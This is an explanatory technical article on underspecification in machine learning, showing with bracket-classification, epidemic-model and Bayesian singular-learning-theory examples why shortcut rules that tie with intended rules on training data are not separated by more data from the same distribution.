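# Underspecification: when a shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well

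## What it means for a shortcut and the intended rule to tie

In machine learning, underspecification means that one training procedure can produce several models that score equally well on the available data but behave differently on other inputs. A model here is a function from inputs to outputs, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. The designers collect those examples with some rule in mind, but a second, unwanted rule may fit them just as well. A model that has learned the unwanted rule will appear to work until it is given an input for which the two rules give different outputs.

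In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as True or False. Suppose the designers want a model that accepts a string only if it is properly nested, meaning that every opening bracket pairs with a later closing one and no bracket is left over. The model should then accept `(())` and reject `(()`, which has an unclosed bracket. A cruder rule, which accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones, gives the same two verdicts. The rules disagree on `))((`, which has equal counts but is not properly nested.

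In a string of length n, let o(j) and c(j) be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols. The counting rule requires o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule requires both o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j. Every nested string therefore has equal counts, so a string can satisfy both rules, only the counting rule, or neither.

| Example | Equal counts? | Properly nested? | In the training data? |
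|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes, with the label True |
| `(()` | no | no | yes, with the label False |
| `))((` | yes | no | no |

(Li and colleagues use only strings of even length, so their data would hold `((()` rather than `(()`. The logic is the same.)

The researchers deliberately excluded strings like `))((` from the training data. They made the False examples by drawing each symbol at random and discarding any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. At length 20, about 16% of random strings have equal counts but bad nesting, so without this step the False examples would have included many of them. Because they were discarded, none of the 200,000 distinct training strings separates the two rules.

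Most of the vocabulary of the subject fits onto this example. The loss is a number for how wrong a model's output is on one input, in the simplest version 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training distribution, P, is the source of the examples, here the generating procedure including its discard step. The expected loss (or risk) of a rule f is its average loss over that source:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with the pair (x, y) drawn from P.

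Developers cannot compute this average for real data, so they estimate it with a held-out test, a batch of examples from the same source that they keep out of training. Li and colleagues held out 1,000 strings and repeated each training set-up with different seeds, numbers that fixed the random choice of initial weights and the random order of the training data.

The intended rule is the one the designers want the model to learn, which here is nesting. A shortcut is a different rule that works on the training distribution but fails on some inputs outside it. The distinction depends on what the designers want, not on the mathematics of the rules. If they had wanted a bracket counter, nesting would be the shortcut, because it would fail on `))((`. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that which solution counts as intended depends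 on the observer, though people often have firm expectations.

### Agreement, equal error and the near tie

A shortcut and the intended rule tie when they have the same expected loss on the training distribution. This can happen in two ways.

In an agreement tie, the rules give the same output on every input the training distribution can produce. The counting rule and the intended rule tie this way in the bracket task, so an ordinary held-out test can't distinguish them. A rule that accepts any string starting with an opening bracket does not tie with them. It is right on every True example, since a nested string has to start that way, but on only about half of the False ones. It is therefore wrong on about a quarter of the data, and such a test would show this.

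More than two rules can tie. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned location. Test images with randomised sizes would have ruled out pixel counting but left shape and location tied, so new data can leave a tie in place if they don't vary the feature that separates the tied rules.

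In an equal-error tie, the rules disagree on some training inputs but are wrong equally often. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 points and two yes-or-no features. The label is positive when exactly one feature is present, and each of the four feature combinations has 25 points. The best linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a single straight boundary, get only three of the four combinations right. There are four such classifiers, each wrong on a different group of 25, so each scores 75% and any two disagree on 50 points.

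A distinguishing example is a labelled input on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. With only two possible labels, exactly one of the rules is wrong on each such example, so an equal-error tie can contain any number of them as long as half favour each rule. One could build such a tie with brackets by including strings like `))((` in the training set and having a careless annotator mark half of them True.

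It also follows that two rules can disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues prove a version of this bound for near-best classifiers. If both rules are perfect on the training distribution, the bound is zero, so any tie between them is an agreement tie. When labels are noisy and no rule predicts well, the bound allows far more disagreement. On COMPAS, a well-known dataset about criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one that disagreed with it on more than 17% of individuals.

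Exact ties are probably rare outside experiments. Near ties are more realistic, with the intended rule fitting slightly better because a few training examples contradict the shortcut. If 20 of 200,000 bracket strings looked like `))((` and carried the correct label, False, the counting rule would be wrong on 0.01% of the data. A held-out test of 1,000 strings would contain 0.1 such strings on average, so both rules would usually get perfect scores. Those scores would not show whether such a small difference affects training. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports one small experiment in which a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both were equally present, but also used the high-level cue once some examples contradicted the low-level one.

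### Underspecified pipelines

A tie is a relation between two rules and a source of data, and it becomes a practical problem when the training procedure can end up at either rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) use "pipeline" for the full procedure of training and validating a predictor, and call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance.

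In the 2020 preprint of that paper, F is the class of functions the model can represent, and the pipeline searches F for a predictor with low expected loss on the training distribution. F* is the set of predictors the pipeline could return whose expected loss is near the best and practically the same. A good held-out score shows that a predictor belongs to F* but not which member it is, and the members may differ a great deal on inputs from other distributions.

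The preprint's simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection, D. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.15 per day with D = 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day and nearly the same curve for the first weeks. But the first epidemic peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%.

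*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. Validation on held-out data enforces accuracy only on data like the training data. If the designers also want the model to work with a new camera, for example, nothing in the procedure enforces that, and whether it works may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

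Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the audiobook recordings had the highest. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could only affect things like the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. This is good evidence that the pipeline is underspecified, but the study did not identify the rules on which the six models differed, so it is not evidence about any particular shortcut.

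Conversely, data can leave two rules tied even when the pipeline can reach only one of them. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut from the stars and moons, even though the images would have been just as ambiguous.

Related research uses the term Rashomon set for a set of models that perform about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A common definition, used in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), includes every model in a given class whose error on a dataset is within some tolerance ε of a reference model's error. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) calls underspecification closely related to Breiman's idea. The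 two are not quite the same, because a Rashomon set defined this way can include models that the pipeline in use would never return.

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of competing models with conflicting predictions. Marx and colleagues require the conflict to occur on the training data. Their definition therefore includes equal-error ties but excludes agreement ties, such as the one between counting and nesting in the bracket task. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) gives a broader definition that can also cover agreement ties. It requires two models to match on a chosen list of performance measures and differ on some further measure, which can be behaviour on inputs from outside the training distribution.

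### When the shortcut does better than the intended rule

Some shortcuts outperform the intended rule on the training distribution, which is a different problem from a tie. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with violet ink before photographing them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a commercial melanoma classifier on 130 lesions, each photographed with and without the ink. The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the benign lesions in the unmarked photographs but only 45.8% in the marked ones, probably because ink appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images.

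If so, the ink carried real information about a doctor's suspicion, and a model that used it could do better on held-out images from the same clinics than a model that looked only at the skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which high accuracy on the training distribution conflicts with good behaviour in deployment. In an underspecified failure, a predictor with the desired behaviour would score just as well, but the data lack the cases that would separate it from the others. D'Amour and colleagues describe this with a term from causal inference, "lack of positivity", which means that some combination of features has no chance of appearing. In the bracket task, the missing combination is equal counts with bad nesting.

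The shortcut and the intended rule tie when they have the same expected loss. If the shortcut's expected loss is slightly higher, they nearly tie. If it is lower, the failure is structural, and a pipeline that fits its data better will rely on the shortcut more.

D'Amour and colleagues use the distinction to make a testable prediction. If a failure is structural, every well-trained run should show the same defect, because the defect improves performance on the training distribution. If the failure comes from underspecification, runs that differ only in their seed should agree within the training distribution but behave differently outside it. The speech models fit the second description. The ink study can't distinguish between the two because it tested only one network.

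When runs score alike on held-out data from the training distribution but differ on other data, that is strong evidence that the training data did not determine which rule the model would learn. A defect shared by every run, however, is not enough to show that the defect is structural. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network, from ten random initialisations each, on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. All three kinds strongly favoured colour, with little variation between runs. Comparing runs alone would suggest a structural failure, even though colour was no more accurate than the other cues. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how well the intended rule would have scored on the same held-out data, and for most real tasks nobody has a model that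 is known to follow that rule.

So when two rules tie, repeated training runs can produce different models or the same model every time. Li and colleagues got different models. On strings like `))((`, some networks counted brackets and others mostly followed the nesting rule. The training labels contained no information about which answer was right for those strings. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that models with equal loss can solve a problem in qualitatively different ways internally, and that these differences later lead to different behaviour on new inputs. When the data do not determine which solution a network reaches, the outcome may depend on the assumptions built into the model before it sees any data (its prior), the geometry of the space of weights, the optimizer, and the random seed.

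## Why more data from the same distribution does not separate them

An obvious response to a tie is to collect more examples. To see what they would change, consider a Bayesian learner, which gives each hypothesis a probability before it sees any data (the prior) and a revised probability afterwards (the posterior). For two hypotheses f and g, the revision is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

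The likelihood ratio compares how probable the two hypotheses make the observed labels. If the examples are independent draws from the training distribution, it is a product with one factor per example:

P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, f) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, g).

A rule outputs a label rather than a probability, so suppose that each rule gives probability 0.99 to the label it outputs and 0.01 to the other label, to allow for annotation mistakes. In the bracket task, let f be the counting rule and g the nesting rule. Both output True for `(())`. The factor is 0.99/0.99 if the string is labelled True and 0.01/0.01 if an annotator has mislabelled it, so it equals 1 in both cases.

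In an agreement tie, no example from the training distribution can change the odds between the two rules. A learner that initially assigns counting four times the probability of nesting will still do so after a million strings. But a single copy of `))((` labeled False would multiply the odds of counting by 0.01/0.99, turning 4 to 1 for counting into about 25 to 1 for nesting.

More data can even make the shortcut more probable. Suppose the learner also considers the rule that accepts any string starting with an opening bracket, and initially assigns probabilities of 0.5 to that rule, 0.4 to counting and 0.1 to nesting. The opening-bracket rule is wrong on about a quarter of the strings, so a few dozen strings nearly eliminate it. Counting and nesting keep their original ratio, so their probabilities rise to about 0.8 and 0.2. The shortcut's probability doubles even though it fits the examples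 no better than the intended rule.

The prior matters less as data accumulates only because the likelihood ratio between better and worse hypotheses keeps growing. In an agreement tie, where the shortcut and the intended rule fit the data equally well, that ratio stays at 1, so the prior keeps its full influence. The common advice that the prior stops mattering once there is enough data therefore doesn't apply to these ties. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) repeats that advice for models with a fixed number of parameters, and adds that more data generally can't repair a model that is itself wrong.

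(The factor is 1 only if both hypotheses attach the same probabilities to their labels. If the learner paired counting with 0.99 and nesting with 0.9, the data could favour one pair over the other, but only because of the noise levels. A learner that is unsure of the noise level, and equally unsure under both rules, is back to a ratio of 1.)

Held-out accuracy can't separate the two rules either, for the same reason. Increasing the test set from 1,000 strings to a million gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on the training distribution, but the counting and nesting rules still get identical scores.

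### When the rules are wrong equally often

When two rules have equal error rates, individual examples can still change the odds between them. Suppose rules f and g are each 90% accurate, give their predicted label a probability of 0.9, and disagree on 10% of inputs. Each rule is right on half of the disagreements. An example that f gets right and g gets wrong multiplies the odds of f over g by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The reverse divides the odds by 9, and examples on which the rules agree don't change them.

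On a logarithmic scale the multiplications become additions. Each disagreement moves the log odds up or down by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 with equal probability, so they follow a random walk without drift. Their average change is zero, but their standard deviation after n examples is

ln 9 × √(0.1 n),

which is about 70 when n = 10,000. Log odds of 70 correspond to odds of roughly 10³⁰ to 1.

For example, suppose that f is right on 516 of 1,000 disagreements and g on 484. A split this uneven is common, and the two rules' accuracies differ by just 0.32 percentage points over the 10,000 examples. Yet the likelihood ratio is 9³², or about 3 × 10³⁰. If the learner starts with even odds, its posterior will lie between 1% and 99% in only about 6% of datasets of this size. In the rest, chance will make it nearly certain of one rule or the other.

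The prior alone determines which rule the posterior favours in an agreement tie, but it has little effect in a large equal-error tie, where the result depends almost entirely on sampling noise. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the shortcut shift the log odds here by 6.9, a tenth of a standard deviation, so the posterior would still favour the intended rule in about 46% of datasets.

The learner becomes confident because it assumes that one of its two hypotheses is true. If f were true with 10% label noise, f would be right on about 900 of the 1,000 disagreements. Both rules fit a 516–484 split very badly, but g fits it slightly worse, and the posterior odds only compare the two. If a third hypothesis gave each label a probability of 0.5 whenever the rules disagree, the same data would favor it over f by more than 10²⁰⁰ to 1. The random walk therefore describes a learner that has to choose between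 two fixed rules. A flexible network might learn the third hypothesis, but the designers still wouldn't get their intended rule, because the network would give each label a probability of 0.5 on every input where the rules differ.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several values as data accumulate, and gave an example in which it never settles within that set. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved that for two equally wrong models, the posterior probability of either one in a large dataset is close to 0 or close to 1, with equal chance. As a dataset grows, that probability can keep swinging between the two extremes forever.

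Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, considered a fair coin where the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior is between 1% and 99% in about 27% of datasets, and after a million tosses in less than 1%. They also found that the outcome depends on whether the two models make different predictions. If the models are equally wrong but distinct, the posterior goes to 0 or 1 with more data, whereas if they are identical, it stays at the prior however wrong they are, as in an agreement tie.

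In evolutionary biology, Bayesian methods often give nearly 100% support to a family tree, and sometimes to conflicting trees for the same species. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found something similar in macroeconomics. An earlier comparison of nine versions of an economic model had given one version a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. In 35% of the resampled datasets, some version got a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same version, and five different ones did so in total.

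They also proved, for linear regression, that the odds vary more from sample to sample when the models' best predictions are further apart. The same is true of the two 90%-accurate rules. If they disagreed on 20% of inputs, the most their error rates allow, the standard deviation after 10,000 examples would be 98 rather than 70. Unfortunately, designers often most want to exclude a shortcut that differs a lot from the intended rule.

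Huggins and Miller's remedy is to compute the posterior on many resampled datasets and average the results. If the resampled datasets are suitably smaller than the original, the averaged posterior probability of each of two equally good models converges to one half. This removes the false confidence but does not help choose between the rules.

### On either side of a tie

The intended rule and the shortcut tie at the boundary between data that favour one and data that favour the other. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Hongmin Li, 2026) describes a model simple enough to locate this boundary exactly. The label and two input features each take the value +1 or −1. The intended feature matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2 and the shortcut feature with probability (1 + ρ)/2, independently of each other. If γ = 0.8, for example, the intended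 feature matches the label 90% of the time.

The rule that copies the shortcut feature has the lower expected error when ρ > γ, and the two rules tie when ρ = γ. Hongmin Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights switches between the rules at the same point. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. When ρ > γ, it puts more weight on the shortcut feature and copies it on every input. When ρ = γ, the two weights are equal, so the weighted sum is zero whenever the features disagree, and the model gives both labels equal probability.

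When the two rules differ in accuracy, more data make the outcome more predictable. Suppose a developer keeps whichever rule made fewer errors on n training examples, and the shortcut is ahead by Δ = ρ − γ. The probability that the developer fails to pick the shortcut is at most exp(−nΔ²/8). If the shortcut is 90% accurate and the intended rule 89%, then Δ = 0.02, and with 100,000 examples this bound is 0.7%. More data would therefore make the wrong choice more certain, or the right one if the accuracies were swapped. When the rules are equally accurate, Δ is zero and the bound is 1 for every n, so it gives no assurance about which rule the developer will pick.

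An agreement tie is the extreme case in which both features match the label on every training example. The features are then identical, so the loss depends only on the sum of their weights. The penalty alone determines how the model divides that sum, and here it splits it evenly.

Whether a learned shortcut causes harm depends on the test distribution. In one of Li's simulations, the shortcut feature was 90% accurate in training and the intended feature 77.5%. In one test setting, the shortcut feature was still 85% accurate, so relying on it was better than following the intended rule. In another, with the same training data, its accuracy fell to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

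If the intended rule has a slightly lower expected loss than the shortcut, more data from the same distribution will eventually help. Over n examples, the expected difference in total loss grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n. In the earlier example, the two rules disagree on 10% of inputs. If the intended rule is right on 51% of those disagreements instead of 50%, its advantage in accuracy is 0.2 percentage points.

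| Training examples | Average log odds for the intended rule | Standard deviation | Chance that the data favour the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44 | 70 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 439 | 220 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,394 | 695 | less than 1 in a billion |

With 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would therefore choose the wrong rule about a quarter of the time, usually with great confidence. Yang and Zhu found the same pattern when they changed the coin hypotheses to 42% and 60% heads, so that 42% was closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still had a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets.

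Near ties are much easier to resolve when the labels are clean. If one bracket string in 10,000 looks like `))((` and is labelled correctly, no example favours counting over nesting, and each of these rare strings multiplies the odds in favour of nesting by 99. Four of them would outweigh prior odds of a million to one against nesting, and about 40,000 strings would be enough to find four. This calculation assumes an ideal Bayesian with two hypotheses. Gradient training may be less sensitive to a handful of examples.

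### Parameters that the data leave open

The argument also applies when the competing hypotheses form a continuous range, as in the epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues, where early case counts fix only β − 1/D (the transmission rate minus one over the average duration). If S people out of a population of N are susceptible and I are infected, the number of infected people changes at the rate

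dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

While S/N is close to 1, the right-hand side reduces to (β − 1/D)I, so the early counts depend only on the difference between β and 1/D.

The peak, which is the largest share of the population infected at once, depends on the product βD, the number of people an infected person would infect if everyone were susceptible. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD. All the parameter pairs below have an early growth rate of 0.1 per day.

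| Duration D (days) | Transmission rate β (per day) | βD | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 11 | 69% |

Strictly speaking, this is a near tie, because the number of susceptible people starts to fall straight away. But when one person in 10,000 is infected, the growth rate has dropped by only about 1% in the top row and by less than 0.1% in the others, and real case counts are far too noisy to show such small changes. More precise counts from the same weeks would mostly improve the estimate of β − 1/D. Counts from later weeks would separate the pairs, since growth slows at a different point for each, but by then the forecast is less useful.

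D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so the model was correct and the only difficulty was finding its parameters. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. Changing the initial guess for D produced very different forecasts that fitted the early data equally well, and the distribution from which they drew the guesses shaped the distribution of forecasts. The starting point thus acted as a prior, although nobody had chosen it to express a belief about the disease. Epidemiologists who advise governments avoid this by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus (for D) and surveys of how often people meet (for β).

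Statisticians call a parameter non-identified if even unlimited data of a given kind would not determine it, and partially identified if the data would narrow it to a range. A Bayesian can still compute a posterior for such a parameter, but Poirier (1998) warns in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior.

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, makes this precise by splitting the parameters into a part φ, which determines the distribution of the data, and a remainder λ, which has no effect on the data once φ is fixed. More data determine φ more precisely, but no dataset changes the distribution of λ given φ. In the epidemic example, φ is the growth rate and λ can be the duration D. For the bracket task, φ would be a model's behaviour on the training distribution and λ its behaviour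 on strings like `))((`.

We can still learn something about λ from φ if the prior connects them. An epidemiologist who is sure that β is at most 0.5 per day can infer from a growth rate of 0.1 that D is at least 2.5 days. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, likewise show that averaging over the identified parameter can make the data informative about a non-identified one. This learning comes from the assumed connection and stops once φ is known, so more early case counts would not narrow D further.

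Gustafson illustrates partial identification with an HIV survey of 787 people, of whom 699 tested negative and 52 positive, while 36 results were missing. If all the missing results were negative, the infection rate in the sample would be 6.6%, and if all were positive it would be 11.2%. A survey a thousand times larger with the same proportion missing would give the same range. If the analyst's prior is uniform over the share of positives among the missing results, the posterior will be too.

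A posterior can hide this by looking more precise than the data justify. In the enlarged survey, a standard 95% interval under that prior would run from about 6.7% to 11.1%, excluding values at both ends that fit the data perfectly well. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that this happens more generally in large samples. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) avoids the problem by placing a prior only on what the data identify and reporting a posterior for the whole range of values consistent with it. The equivalent for two tied rules would be to report both.

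Gustafson also compared the assumption that the missing results were missing at random with the assumption that they might not be. The survey cannot test whether they were missing at random, yet the odds moved by a factor of 3.73 in favour of random missingness. This happened because each assumption came with its own prior for how many results would be missing, and the prior paired with random missingness gave more probability to the small share that was missing. With unlimited data in the same proportions, the factor would level off at about 3.8.

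If two fixed rules make the same predictions on the training distribution, more data from it cannot change the odds between them. It can still change the odds between two families of parameter settings, even when the best members of each fit equally well. In a neural network, many settings of the weights can implement counting and many others can implement nesting, and the posterior depends on how much of the weight space each family occupies.

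## How a Bayesian posterior over network weights chooses between tied solutions

Many settings of the weights implement the same rule, and together they form a region. In a common type of network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so every exact counting solution has equivalents with different weights. Near misses, which count slightly inaccurately, surround the exact solutions. The weights that implement the nesting rule form their own region.

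A Bayesian learner with a prior over weights finds the probability of a rule such as "counting" by adding up the probability of all the weights that implement it, exactly or approximately. Training data rule out approximate versions that get some examples wrong, and this can remove a larger share of the weights for one rule than for another. The relative probability of two rules can therefore change even if they never disagree on the training distribution.

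The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind.

### How fast a region shrinks

Let the loss on one example be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the example's label, and let L(w) be the expected loss with weights w. Let w\* be the best-fitting weights in some region. The nearby weights whose expected loss is within ε of L(w\*) fill a certain volume, V(ε). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the complexity of the solution at w\* by how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero:

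V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (not the same as Gustafson's λ). The multiplicity m is a positive integer, usually 1 in simple cases, and c is a constant. When m = 1, the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, they form a cross along the two axes, and λ = 1/4. Reducing ε 10,000-fold shrinks the disc's area 10,000-fold but the cross's area only about 10-fold.

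A low λ means that the weights don't need to be set very precisely. λ is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error. If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d weights, λ is d/2, so each direction that the data constrain adds one half. Directions that don't affect the loss add nothing, so a network's λ can be far below half its number of weights.

### The odds between two regions

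Suppose the learner has seen n examples. Let Lₙ(w) be the average loss on them and φ(w) the prior density. The evidence for a region U is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, added up over the region:

Zₙ(U) = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, over w in U.

The posterior probability of U is proportional to Zₙ(U). The free energy is Fₙ(U) = −log Zₙ(U), so the region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability. Watanabe's formula, applied to one region, is

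Fₙ(U) = nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The first term measures how badly the best weights in the region fit the data, and the second penalizes complexity. The third is a small correction that lowers the free energy when m is above 1. O(1) collects the remaining terms, which stay bounded in probability as n grows and include the effect of the prior density at w\*.

The λ log n term follows from the definition of λ. After n examples, weights whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have lost most of their probability. The surviving volume is therefore about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. The exact integral, with the expected loss in place of the average and a flat prior, gives the same power:

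∫ exp(−nε) dV(ε) = c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function and contributes only a constant. Minus the logarithm of this is λ log n plus a constant.

Now let A and B be the regions around two competing solutions. Subtracting their free energies gives

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = n[Lₙ(w_B) − Lₙ(w_A)] + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + smaller terms.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) applies this formula to the bracket task, with one region for counting and one for nesting. If the two solutions give the same probabilities on every training string, the formula's first bracketed term is zero for every dataset, and the difference in λ determines which solution the posterior favors. Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior increasingly concentrates on the one with the lowest λ. Watanabe called this internal model selection.

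Suppose the shortcut's λ is 2 lower than the intended rule's. The log odds in the shortcut's favour are then 2 log n plus smaller terms, so the odds grow as n², up to a constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 multiplies them by 100. A gap of 2 is not especially large. In a quadratic bowl, it means that the data constrain the weights in four more directions for the intended rule than for the shortcut.

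This is consistent with the earlier result for two fixed rules. The odds between one weight setting that counts perfectly and an equally confident one that checks nesting perfectly still never change. Nearby settings become less probable relative to these two because they give slightly worse probabilities on some training strings.

For instance, suppose λ is 1 for the shortcut and 3 for the intended rule. As the training set grows from 100 to 10,000 examples, the tolerance of about 1/n becomes 100 times stricter. The surviving volume shrinks by a factor of 100 around the shortcut and by a factor of a million around the intended rule. The odds therefore shift toward the shortcut by a factor of 10,000, even though no example contradicts either rule.

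More data from the same distribution therefore moves the posterior towards the simpler region, whichever rule that region implements. This helps the designers if the intended rule has the lower λ, but makes their problem worse if the shortcut does.

### When the intended rule fits slightly better

In a near tie, the two terms pull in opposite directions. Let ΔL be the amount by which the shortcut's expected loss exceeds the intended rule's, and Δλ the amount by which its λ is lower. Ignoring the smaller terms, the posterior switches from the shortcut to the intended rule when

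nΔL = Δλ log n.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write the same condition as n/log n < Δλ/ΔL. While it holds, the simpler, less accurate region has the higher posterior probability. With Δλ = 2, the preferred region changes at the following values of n.

| Loss gap per example (ΔL) | Shortcut leads until about |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,460 examples |
| 0.001 | 19,800 examples |
| 0.0001 | 248,000 examples |
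| 0 | no crossing |

(The equation also has a solution just above n = 1, where the formula means nothing.)

The posterior switches from the shortcut to the intended rule fairly quickly. With a gap of 0.01, it favors the shortcut by about 45 to 1 at 1,000 examples and the intended rule by about 120 to 1 at 2,000. If the gap is ten times smaller, the switch comes after more than ten times as many examples, because the complexity term keeps growing with the number of examples.

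In the earlier near tie with clean labels, one bracket string in 10,000 looked like `))((`, and both rules gave probability 0.99 to their verdicts. Each such string adds ln 99 ≈ 4.6 more to the counting rule's loss than to the nesting rule's, so ΔL is about 0.00046. If counting had a λ lower by 2, the posterior would start to favor nesting at about 47,000 strings, which would include four or five of the rare ones on average. A learner choosing between two fixed rules with even prior odds would reach 99 to 1 for nesting after the first rare string.

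With ΔL = 0, the loss term never grows, so a shortcut region that leads because of its lower λ need not lose that lead. A strong prior for the intended rule only delays the shortcut's lead. If the smaller terms together favor the intended region by a million to one, the shortcut's n² factor cancels that advantage at n = 1,000, and the shortcut leads by a growing margin after that.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested a crossing calculation of this kind against samples from an actual posterior. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and in the relevant solutions the arrows form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ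 of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free.

The two-term equation predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which favours the pentagon because its weights are smaller, and this raised the prediction to 601. In their samples, the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples. This is a good result for the formula, but the network was tiny, they could calculate its λ values exactly, and the two solutions were not tied.

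### Where the argument weakens

The formula applies to large n, and nobody can say in general how large n has to be. Chen and colleagues' constant shifted the crossing by about a third in the example above. For another pair of solutions, it moved the predicted crossing from 327 examples to 380. They warn that for crossings at very small n, slight changes in λ or the constants can determine whether a crossing exists. Murfet and Troiani (2026), who study Bayesian learning over computer programs in *Programs as Singularities*, also expect the lower-order terms to matter and call λ a starting point for the theory. They add that at small or moderate n, a program that gets some training inputs wrong can dominate a correct one if its λ is low enough.

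If the two regions have equal λ, the posterior favors the one with the larger multiplicity m. For example, a network that computes w₁w₂x and has to output zero has a loss proportional to w₁²w₂², which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The posterior odds favoring this solution over one with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 grow only in proportion to log n. This factor is about 14 at a million examples and 21 at a billion, so in practice it is nearly constant. If m is also equal, the odds stop growing with n and depend on the prior and the finer geometry of the regions, much as the odds between two fixed rules depend on the prior.

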